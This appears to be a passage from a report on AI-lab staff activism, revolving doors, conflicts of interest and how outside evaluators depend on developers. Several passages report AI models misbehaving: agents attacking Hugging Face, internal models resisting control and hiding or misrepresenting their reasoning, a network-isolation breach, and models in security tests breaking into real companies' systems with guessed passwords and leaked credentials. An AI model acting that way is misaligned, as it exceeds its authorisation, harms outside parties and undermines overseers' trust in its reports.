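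The letter was also not a vote for speed. OpenAI's summary of an outside law firm's review, published in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner's account suggests that safety was part of that breakdown, but the staff did not know this when they signed. Whatever they intended, their letter restored an executive who went on to expand the capability programme, and it showed later directors what might happen if they tried to remove him.

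### Google's military contracts

Five years earlier, Google staff had campaigned for restraint. Google had a contract to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In April 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war. They asked the company to cancel the project and adopt a policy against ever building warfare technology. More than 4,000 employees eventually signed, about 5 per cent of the workforce, and about a dozen people resigned.

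On 1 June 2018, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. According to Gizmodo, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. A week later Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other military work. The staff had won most of what they asked for, and there is good evidence that they caused the decision, because Greene named the backlash as a reason.

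Giving in also cost Google little. Leaked emails put the initial contract at about $15 million, although Google's sales staff hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. The programme continued. The journalist Garrison Lovely notes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Palantir, a data analysis company, took over Google's role.

Similar campaigns have since failed. Lovely writes that in 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. Early in 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 from OpenAI signed a letter opposing the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. More than 600 Google employees then asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. Google nevertheless agreed to give the Pentagon its AI on classified systems for "any lawful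 use".

The later letters had fewer signatories in a much larger company, and Google had more to lose by refusing the work. It could grant its staff's request in 2018 by giving up $15 million, but doing so in 2026 might have lost it the government's goodwill. The Trump administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to accept a similar deal without guarantees on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Several other companies had also agreed to the Pentagon's terms, so Google could expect a competitor to take any work it declined.

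After these defeats, Google DeepMind's staff in Britain voted to unionise. They want a commitment against technology whose main purpose is to cause harm, an independent ethics body, and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. They have discussed holding "research strikes" if Google refuses, in which they would keep making minor updates but withhold work that would significantly improve products such as Gemini, Google's main AI model. This would put pressure on Google because the staff are hard to replace, and nobody would have to leave. But the strikes' effect would be hard to measure, and managers might not notice a modest slowdown for some time.

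### Pacing the Frontier

The largest joint statement by AI staff, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it asked nothing of its signatories' employers.

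The public list had 1,134 signatories on the first evening, according to a copy in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), and 1,324 by early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The signatories included Dario Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Joe Carlsmith, who had written about his conflict of interest over Anthropic shares, also signed. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the campaign, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

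Most employees did not sign the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a first-day count by the researcher Andrew Trask, who took his staff totals from LinkedIn. The table compares that count with the earlier letters.

| Letter | Signatories | Approximate share of staff | Joint threat to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | More than 700 | More than 90% | Yes |
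| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | 5% | No |
| Pacing the Frontier, Anthropic staff | 546 | 9.8% | No |
| Pacing the Frontier, OpenAI staff | 350 | 3.3% | No |
| Pacing the Frontier, Google staff | 199 | 1.9% | No |

The Google figure in the last row is probably too high, because it compares signatories from all of Google with a staff total close to that of DeepMind alone. thezvi also notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing, and that senior people were much more likely to sign than the averages suggest. Altman is not among the OpenAI leaders thezvi lists, although OpenAI endorsed the letter. Staff who did not sign may have disagreed, stayed silent out of caution or not seen the letter in time.

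On the first evening, 267 signatories, almost a quarter, were anonymous. That is surprising for a statement that chief executives had endorsed. Some of these signatories may have feared their employer, and others may have wanted to avoid public attention. The proportion was higher in the 2024 Right to Warn letter, where six of the 13 signatories withheld their names, according to The Hill.

OpenAI and Anthropic quickly supported the statement, which required no change in their plans. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework. Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed, said around the same time that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report.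 The test results and the Hugging Face attack are enough to explain OpenAI's decision, and no public evidence shows that the letter changed it.

The letter may still have made it easier for people to speak. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI developer Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. An employee who worries about the pace of development may keep quiet for fear of being the only one, and a public list of a thousand names removes that fear. This effect is plausible but hard to measure.

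Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, accused the signatories of toning down their message. He argued that the authorities would close a bridge if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. thezvi defended the mild wording, arguing that a stronger statement would have attracted fewer signatories, and fewer senior ones. Both points are reasonable. The number of signatories shows how many people supported preparing for a slowdown, but it is weak evidence of how many would support having one.

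### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had signed the July statement. On 8 September 2026 he announced he was leaving the company and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He said neither company was acting responsibly. In an interview the next day, he described his decision as mostly gradual and emotional, and said incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had added to his concern.

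Other researchers had resigned with public warnings before Coxon did. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described departures from Anthropic and OpenAI in one week that February. Coxon's resignation drew more attention, probably because it came after the Hugging Face attack and the July statement. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that Coxon had taken "the group chat public", according to a New York Times article carried by the Irish Times and based on interviews with a dozen AI employees.

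Several people who stayed in their jobs then spoke under their own names. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years, though he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Julie Steele of OpenAI said companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind said he feared AI would "kill us all". All three had signed the July statement.

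Six of the people interviewed said that AI workers were also urging executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards. This request was more demanding than the one in July because the workers were addressing their own employers. Altman told employees at a meeting that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. Altman and Musk quickly agreed with him.

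The sequence suggests that staff had some influence, but several leaders were already moving in this direction. Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved AI safety well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had paused some of its work the previous month. Coxon and his colleagues may have affected the timing and tone of what executives said, but no public record shows that they caused a particular pause. Neither Altman's conditional offer nor Amodei's essay committed a company to stop alone.

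On 10 September, two days after Coxon's announcement, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to strengthen safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage. That advice addresses the problem that doubters who leave weaken the position of those who remain. The coalition launched without a specific demand to a named company, so there is no outcome to assess yet.

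### The Axios report of November 2026

The debate inside the companies became public again on 24 November 2026, when Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it.

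The sources' accounts support the claim that there was a serious dispute, but they do not show how many people were worried. By Trask's July count, Anthropic and OpenAI had about 16,000 employees between them, so two dozen people would be less than 0.2 per cent, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. People who speak to a reporter are also more likely to be worried than their colleagues. An anonymous staff survey would be much better evidence of how many were worried, especially if it separated people who work on the newest models from those who only hear about them.

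The employees had no common demand. Some thought the companies could solve the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping future frontier models inside the companies, which would protect the public from misuse but leave fewer outside checks on the staff using them. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases.

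OpenAI had published those requirements on 18 November, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), so the Axios report could not have caused them. OpenAI's September halt followed a breach of network isolation, which is enough to explain it without staff pressure. The timing at Anthropic is more suggestive, because news of its broader pause on releases came on 30 November, six days after the report. But its spokesperson had already mentioned a delay in pre-training, and the prospectus had disclosed a delay before that. Private arguments among staff could have influenced either company much earlier, but no public document shows that they did.

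Some sources feared that executives would choose profits over safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Anthropic's shares slipped below their listing price on the day of the report, but nobody can tell whether the report contributed. Any Anthropic employees who spoke to Mills probably held shares that they could not yet sell, and chose to risk bad publicity five days after the listing. Their willingness to talk is some evidence that owning shares doesn't keep every employee quiet, although anonymity protected their careers.

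### Asking governments or asking one's employer

A campaign for government action usually costs staff less than asking their own employer to stop. Consider the employee with 50,000 Anthropic shares, worth $4.15 million at the listing price. Suppose that stopping alone would cut the share price by 10 per cent, and that a staff campaign would raise the chance of this by 20 percentage points. The campaign's expected cost to the employee would be

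$4.15 million × 0.10 × 0.20 = $83,000.

Suppose instead that the staff petition governments to slow every company, and this raises the chance of a slowdown by only 2 percentage points. If the slowdown cut the share price by only 5 per cent, because no rival would gain ground, the expected cost would be about $4,000. Even if it made the shares worthless, the expected cost would be $83,000, the same as in the first case. In this invented example, the petition has a low expected cost mainly because it is unlikely to succeed. An industry-wide slowdown might even help the owners of leading companies if it stopped smaller rivals from catching up.

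The professional risk also differs. An employee who asks for a pause at work may be opposing their manager's plans, whereas an Anthropic employee who signed the July statement was agreeing with the chief executive. Executives can also call for restraint without slowing their own companies. Amodei could sign a request to the government without delaying a model, and Altman's offer to slow down alongside rivals would require nothing of OpenAI unless the rivals accepted.

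When signing a request takes little sacrifice, the signature is weaker evidence of how much the person would give up, but the request can still be right. Anthropic cited a collective action problem when it dropped its promise to pause, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem across the industry. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down also risk breaking competition law. Staff who accept this reasoning have a good reason to ask governments to act, even if they would gladly make the sacrifices a pause requires.

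A company's response when governments propose real constraints is stronger evidence. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing publicly and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states to require outside audits. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that no government had yet required, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, who had signed the July statement, acknowledged that the company did not yet have such a policy and called this "the big issue". Staff who support a slowdown could press their employers to stop opposing such laws, which would be a smaller sacrifice than a pause and easier to verify.

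Staff could also use a conditional pledge to ask more of their employers without acting alone. Each person would promise to refuse work on a new training run once, say, 60 per cent of the people who run such training at every leading company had made the same promise. Until then, an independent organisation would keep the names secret. As with OpenAI's 2023 letter, people would act because others were acting, but the pledge would also reduce the fear that one company would fall behind another. A developer with few signatories, as xAI was in July, could still prevent the pledge from taking effect.

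Such a pledge would need money and legal protection for the people who made it. A commenter in the forum discussion *What if AI safety employees unionised* suggests strike funds, pay in cash instead of shares, and contracts under which shares keep vesting during a strike. The commenter also warns that researchers may soon lose their power if AI systems can improve themselves within nine months, as some people in the industry expect. Lovely expects full automation of AI research to take longer but agrees that it would let companies replace their scarcest staff with computer chips. He thinks employees can influence whether their employers sign military contracts, but doubts they can dissuade the companies from automating research.

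## Founders, alumni and moves between companies, funders and government

Many of the people who now compete to build frontier AI used to be colleagues. Former OpenAI staff founded several of the developers, and developers recruit from one another. The grant-makers that fund safety research and the government institutes that test new models also hire from this small field.

### Who moved where, and when

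In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy was one of the largest funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. He shared a house with Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant.

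The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020, partly because they thought Sam Altman was neglecting safety research in favour of commercial products, as Mathews and Goldman report in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (2025). Seven of them founded Anthropic, and The Straits Times noted in September 2026 that all seven had stayed together. Karnofsky remained on OpenAI's board into 2021, when his wife, Daniela Amodei, was already building a competitor. He joined Anthropic in January 2025.

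| Date | Person | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Jade Leung | OpenAI to the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) |
| 2023–24 | Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind, and OpenAI before that, to the same institute |
| April 2024 | Paul Christiano | A research non-profit he founded after leaving OpenAI, to the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI to Anthropic |
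| June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI to Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded |
| August 2024 and February 2025 | John Schulman | OpenAI to Anthropic, then to Thinking Machines |
| 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US institute to Anthropic |
| 2025 | Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI to Meta, as chief scientist of its new AI laboratory |
| October 2025 | Rishi Sunak | Former British prime minister, to advisory posts at Anthropic and Microsoft |
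| January 2026 | Barret Zoph | Thinking Machines back to OpenAI |

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines, and Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, started xAI in 2023. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, helped write the White House's AI plan in 2025.

Most people who change companies are less prominent. SignalFire estimated in 2025 that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. OpenAI's larger staff may explain part of the gap, and the estimate draws on online career profiles, which are an imperfect record.

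### Former colleagues as rivals

When staff leave to found a competitor, they know their old employer's methods and plans, and each company has reason to fear the other. The launch of ChatGPT is the best-documented example. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in the Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders decided to release a chatbot quickly after hearing that Anthropic, which is run by former OpenAI staff, was developing one. Hao and Warzel described the rivalry as personal. Anthropic had already trained Claude but held it back, partly out of concern about starting a race. Competition from former colleagues therefore seems to have led OpenAI to escalate even though Anthropic was showing restraint.

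OpenAI had other competitors, including Google, and investors were pushing companies to move faster. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes venture capital firms that feared missing out and so invested in almost anything connected with AI, or followed whichever firm was leading. Former OpenAI staff probably sped up an existing race rather than starting it.

The pressure a new rival adds depends on how many rivals a company already has. Suppose each rival has a 20 per cent chance of launching a better product in the next three months. A company with three rivals faces a 49 per cent chance that at least one of them will beat it, and a fourth rival raises the chance to 59 per cent. Anthropic's founding in 2021, when OpenAI had few close competitors, probably added more pressure than the founding of a similar company would today.

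### How knowledge and recruits spread

Researchers who change jobs can take their methods with them. In a 2017 paper, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Dario Amodei and two colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a system by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. They wanted AI systems to follow human wishes that are hard to write down as rules. Amodei and Brown later co-founded Anthropic, Leike worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and Christiano went into government. OpenAI used a version of the method to make ChatGPT helpful and polite, so a technique developed for safety also made chatbots much easier to sell.

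Knowledge of how to build more powerful models spreads in the same way. Niki Parmar was one of the Google researchers who invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Mathews and Goldman, she co-founded two start-ups before joining Anthropic. Amazon hired most of the first start-up's team, and Google invested in the second.

California, where most of these companies are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. A developer there can protect its documents, but it can't stop researchers from taking what they have learned to another company. This weakens the case for one company to slow down alone. Researchers frustrated by a pause can move to a company that has not paused, which shortens the cautious company's lead and may end the pause sooner.

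### Loyalty and criticism

Friendship may lead people to criticise a company less than its conduct deserves. There is little public evidence for this, and some evidence against it. Leike publicly criticised OpenAI within days of resigning, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its leadership. People who leave in anger are unlikely to hold back criticism of their former employer, but they may be more protective of the company where their friends now work.

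Helen Toner worked at Open Philanthropy before she joined OpenAI's board. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic for delaying Claude and criticised OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. According to The New York Times, Altman complained to her that the paper was dangerous for OpenAI, and she defended it as academic work. When the board dismissed Altman the next month, it approached Dario Amodei about replacing him and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, according to Reuters. He declined.

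Anthropic had in fact delayed its model, and few people had experience of running such a company, so these events are weak evidence of favouritism towards Anthropic. A better test would compare how the same commentators react when different companies do similar things. OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 both made parts of their safety frameworks depend on what competitors do. If people with friends at Anthropic condemned OpenAI's change but excused Anthropic's, without pointing to a relevant difference, loyalty would be a plausible explanation.

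### The hope of a future job

Economists call movement between regulators and the companies they oversee the revolving door. It is common in finance. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* cites a 2017 count by Shive and Forster, who found that 31 per cent of 994 listed financial companies had a director or senior executive with experience at the Federal Reserve or another financial authority. The fear is that an official who hopes to work for a company will judge it too kindly, even without a secret bargain or a conscious plan.

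Credit analysts at rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and some leave to work for a company they have rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared these analysts' ratings with those of other agencies, which should also have noticed if a company's finances had really improved. The departing analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but there was no sign that they inflated other companies' ratings. The inflated ratings also became less informative about the companies' credit quality.

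Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, describe that effect as modest, at about 10 per cent of a standard deviation in the ratings. They found a larger effect among US patent examiners, many of whom leave to join the law firms that file applications for inventors. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical field, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked. In a sample of about 1.02 million applications, of which 63 per cent succeeded, examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them. The effect remained when the researchers compared each examiner's decisions about future employers with the same examiner's decisions about other firms.

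The examiners were also lenient towards firms that never hired them. Their grant rate was 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, compared with about 8.5 points higher for the employer itself. They were most lenient in years when firms were recruiting heavily. Patents granted to future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests they were weaker.

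Patent examiners seemed to favour firms they later joined, and the hope of a job is a more likely explanation than admiration for firms that happened to send them good applications. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at where the examiners had studied, since they had chosen their universities before deciding on any patents. Those who later joined law firms tended to find jobs near their old universities, and had been more lenient towards firms in those areas. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.

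Hoping for a job can also make people work harder. Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 ratings of complex securities. She measured accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later corrected each rating. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than comparable colleagues were 78 per cent more likely to move to a prestigious bank that sold such securities. When an analyst's chances of being hired rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38 to 44 per cent. But analysts who were generous to a particular bank were more likely to be hired by that bank, so an analyst could be careful in general and still favour one possible employer.

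Nobody appears to have run a comparable study of officials who test AI models, and there may be too few of them. The difference in pay between government and industry is probably much larger than it was for the patent examiners. Suppose a government tester earns $180,000 a year and could earn $800,000 at a developer. If a harsh report would lower the chance of an offer by 5 percentage points, its expected cost to the tester over four years is

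4 × ($800,000 − $180,000) × 0.05 = $124,000.

That is about eight months' salary. For a patent examiner who earns $75,000 and could start at a law firm earning $160,000, the same calculation gives $17,000.

The incentive can also favour rigour. If finding a serious flaw raised a tester's chance of a job offer by 5 percentage points, the tester would have an expected gain of $124,000 as a reason to look harder, and AI companies hire people who are good at breaking their models. The effect depends largely on what employers notice. They can easily see that a tester has found a clever attack, but they may never learn that a tester missed one. A tester can also do impressive technical work and still word the conclusion gently. The same problem affects outside evaluators whose staff have friends or job prospects at the companies they check.

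### Officials and advisers with AI holdings

It is harder to prove that an official hopes for a future job than that they own an investment. US criminal law bars officials from taking a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their finances. According to an ethics agreement published by the Office of Government Ethics, the ban also applies when the matter would affect the finances of someone whose interests the law treats as the official's own, such as a spouse. An official with such a conflict can take part only with a written waiver or under an exemption.

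David Sacks, a venture capitalist, received conflict-of-interest waivers while he was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reports that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings after his appointment, and that at least $85 million of this was his own. They sold much less of their AI portfolio. Alabama Public Radio (2025) reports that Sacks gave up investments in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but that he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in companies with some involvement in AI. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, said the waiver gave him "basically carte blanche to influence U.S. policy on artificial intelligence".

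Sacks's spokeswoman told the New York Times that the accusation of a conflict was false. She said he had followed the rules, had sold the kinds of AI holdings that ethics officials told him to sell, and had lost money by serving. Following the rules does not rule out a conflict of interest, because officials can permit one. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, critics of the waiver for his cryptocurrency holdings objected that his financial disclosure form was not public, so outsiders could not check the facts behind the waiver.

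Sacks also kept his job at Craft while advising the president, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2025). This was allowed because he was a special government employee, who may work up to 130 days in a 12-month period. He left the role in March 2026 on reaching that limit and became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. While he was in the role, the administration loosened restrictions on selling AI chips to China. There is no public evidence that his investments influenced that decision. He had argued openly that the world should run on American technology, and it is not obvious whether investments in a large number of AI software companies would gain or lose value from the looser restrictions.

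Britain was stricter with Ian Hogarth, an investor whose holdings included Anthropic. When he became head of the country's AI taskforce in 2023, the government announced that he would sell his personal stakes in companies building large AI models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute later that year. Without the sale, he would have chaired the institute while owning part of a company whose models it tested.

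Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, now advises Anthropic. The committee that reviewed former ministers' jobs warned that the company might appear to gain unfair access to government, and told him not to lobby on its behalf for two years after leaving office. Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity he founded with his wife. There is no evidence that he favoured Anthropic while in office, but the prospect of such jobs could influence future ministers.

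### Funders and relatives with a stake

Several people who fund AI safety research have also invested in AI developers. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the field, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) reports that the round raised $124 million at a valuation of $623 million. The size of Tallinn's stake is not public, and he told the newspaper's technology site that several later rounds had diluted it. If later rounds reduced an investor's percentage by three-quarters, $1 million invested at that valuation would still have been worth about $500 million or more when Anthropic went public.

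Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that he was torn about Anthropic, because it focused on safety but also added to the number of companies building powerful AI. In March of that year, he signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. This is some evidence that his investment in Anthropic did not silence him, but it is not conclusive, because Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the time and might have caught up during a pause.

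FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, invested $500 million in Anthropic while he was also funding work on AI risk. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold Anthropic shares for $884 million to repay customers, according to Mathews and Goldman. A safety organisation that took Bankman-Fried's money therefore depended on a part-owner of a company it might have wanted to criticise. Groups that relied on Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz were in the same position until the pair moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit.

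Karnofsky had both a family tie to Anthropic and direct influence over its safety rules. In 2024, before he joined the company, he argued in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment that companies should commit in advance to safeguards for dangerous capabilities. He disclosed in the paper that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. At Anthropic he worked on the company's own commitments of that kind. The company confirmed this to Mathews and Goldman, and said he reported to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder with a very large shareholding.

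A federal official whose spouse owned such a stake would normally need a waiver to work on rules affecting the company. Private companies have no such requirement, and Karnofsky's interest differs from his colleagues' mainly in size. By disclosing it in 2024, he gave readers a reason to read his argument carefully. Disclosure could not provide a supervisor without a large stake in the result, which he lacked when he later worked at Anthropic.

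### What these networks contribute

Very few people have trained or tested a frontier model, and almost all of them learned to do so while working for a developer. A government institute that refused to hire them would have to rely on the companies' own explanations. Irving and Christiano had spent years working on AI safety before they joined government, and they knew which questions to ask. Officials who later move to a developer can tell colleagues what a government test is likely to examine. That helps the company fix problems, but it may also help it prepare for the test.

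Safety practices spread through the same connections. The group Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI developed early tests of whether a model could act dangerously on its own, and helped shape the idea behind Anthropic's safety framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, though competitors, tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. It is easier to trust a rival's testers after working with them, though no record shows that old friendships made this testing possible.

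Friends at other companies can also pass on warnings before they become public. This benefit is hard to separate from the harm, since someone who warns a friend about a dangerous model may also reveal how to build it.

### Registers, waiting periods and sales

A public register of interests is the cheapest remedy. It would list the shareholdings, recent employers, grants and close family ties of senior officials, advisers and funders. It would have let outsiders check the claims behind Sacks's waivers. It should also record job offers once negotiations begin. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, which the register could limit by covering only people with real influence and by giving ranges instead of exact sums.

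Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased if disclosure is the only safeguard. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), advisers helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those advisers suggested about $20 on average when their interest was secret and about $24 when they had to reveal it. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the increase. Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate after giving a warning, so a register of interests works best when it leads to a decision about who may do the work.

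Cooling-off periods bar officials from taking certain jobs or lobbying former colleagues for some time after they leave. They limit the value of fresh contacts and confidential information, but do less to reduce the incentive created by the prospect of a job. If the tester in the earlier example had to wait six months on full government pay, they would lose $310,000 of the extra $2.48 million they expected to earn over four years, leaving about seven-eighths of the incentive. A much longer ban would remove more of it, but Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that such rules can discourage talented people from joining the government.

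Kempf suggests that a ban covering only the companies an analyst has recently rated would do less harm than a general one. That works when analysts have dozens of banks to choose from. An AI institute may test models from every leading developer, so even a narrow ban could keep its staff out of most of the field. Paying staff while they wait out the ban would make it fairer and would not cost much. For an institute that loses eight testers a year to developers, six months' pay for each would come to $720,000.

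Divestment is the clearest answer to a financial interest and makes most sense for people who set policy or lead an institute, but it can be very expensive for the seller. Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold between September 2025 and its listing, so a researcher who sold shares to join the government at the start of that period would have given up most of what they were later worth. US tax law lets officials postpone capital gains tax when they have to sell, but it excludes special government employees such as Sacks. Many Anthropic employees cannot yet sell because of the lock-up, so an institute that hired one now would have to keep them away from Anthropic's models.

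The patent study found leniency towards possible employers before any negotiations started, and none of these measures does much about that. Moody's practice of having a separate team revisit each rating is more promising. A government institute could ask a second tester, who did not know the first one's conclusion, to reassess a sample of models, and could compare each tester's past judgements with problems that emerged later. Higher pay would also help. Raising the tester's salary from $180,000 to $400,000 would cut the expected cost of a harsh report from $124,000 to $80,000. For 100 testers this would cost $22 million a year, far more than paid waiting periods, but it would attract skilled people instead of driving them away.

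## Contractors and outside evaluators who depend on the companies they check

An evaluator who owns no shares in a developer and doesn't want to work there can still need its goodwill. The developer usually decides which evaluators to invite, what they may see, how long they have, what they may publish and whether they come back, and it may also pay them.

### What the developer controls

Payment is the most familiar source of pressure. The accountants in Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore's experiment leaned towards even an imaginary client, so a firm that earns much of its income from one developer has good reason to doubt its own neutrality. Refusing payment helps, but the evaluator still depends on developers in other ways. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, takes no fee for its evaluations, but according to its *Featured Research*, it relies on developers,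 including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, for access to their models and free use of them.

Access determines which dangers an evaluator can find. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models in 2025, Anthropic supplied the non-public evidence through internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. Such a reviewer can spot a bad argument fairly easily but will struggle to notice a danger the company never documented. Lack of time also limits what evaluators can find, because they have to accept more of the company's explanations.

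A company with the right to block publication can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators write ten reports on a company and three are unfavourable. If the company blocks two of those three, readers will see one unfavourable report in eight. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but information a developer considers a trade secret may also be evidence of a risk.

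The choice of evaluator can bias the result even if all the candidates are honest. If five evaluators use different methods and each has a 20 per cent chance of mistakenly calling a dangerous model safe, picking one at random gives a 20 per cent chance of a mistaken approval. A developer that can predict their conclusions from earlier reports has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one who will approve the model, assuming their errors are independent. An evaluator who wants the next contract also has a reason to become known as easy to work with.

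A paid contractor risks losing income after an unwelcome report, while an unpaid evaluator such as METR risks losing access. Governments pay the staff of the British and American AI institutes, which Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* names among the company's outside testers. But both institutes have relied largely on developers' voluntary cooperation, so they could lose access too.

### Irregular and its four clients

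Irregular is a security company that AI developers hire to test their models' hacking abilities. It emerged in 2026 that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had entered real companies' computer systems during Irregular's tests. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular that left machines running Claude connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described the machines as offline.

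Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. In one test, Gemini was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one, and it guessed a password to the real company's service. In the other two cases, it found login details in public online repositories and used them. Google said it had made sure the affected companies knew, and that the model had stopped in all three cases.

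Irregular said it had told the developers about the problem in late July. Anthropic disclosed its incidents at the end of that month, Meta confirmed its own in early August, and Google did so on 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that the public learned of a single fault in stages. When Martin asked Irregular in August whether other clients were affected, a spokesperson said its investigation was continuing and declined to give details, although Irregular later said it had already told Google by then.

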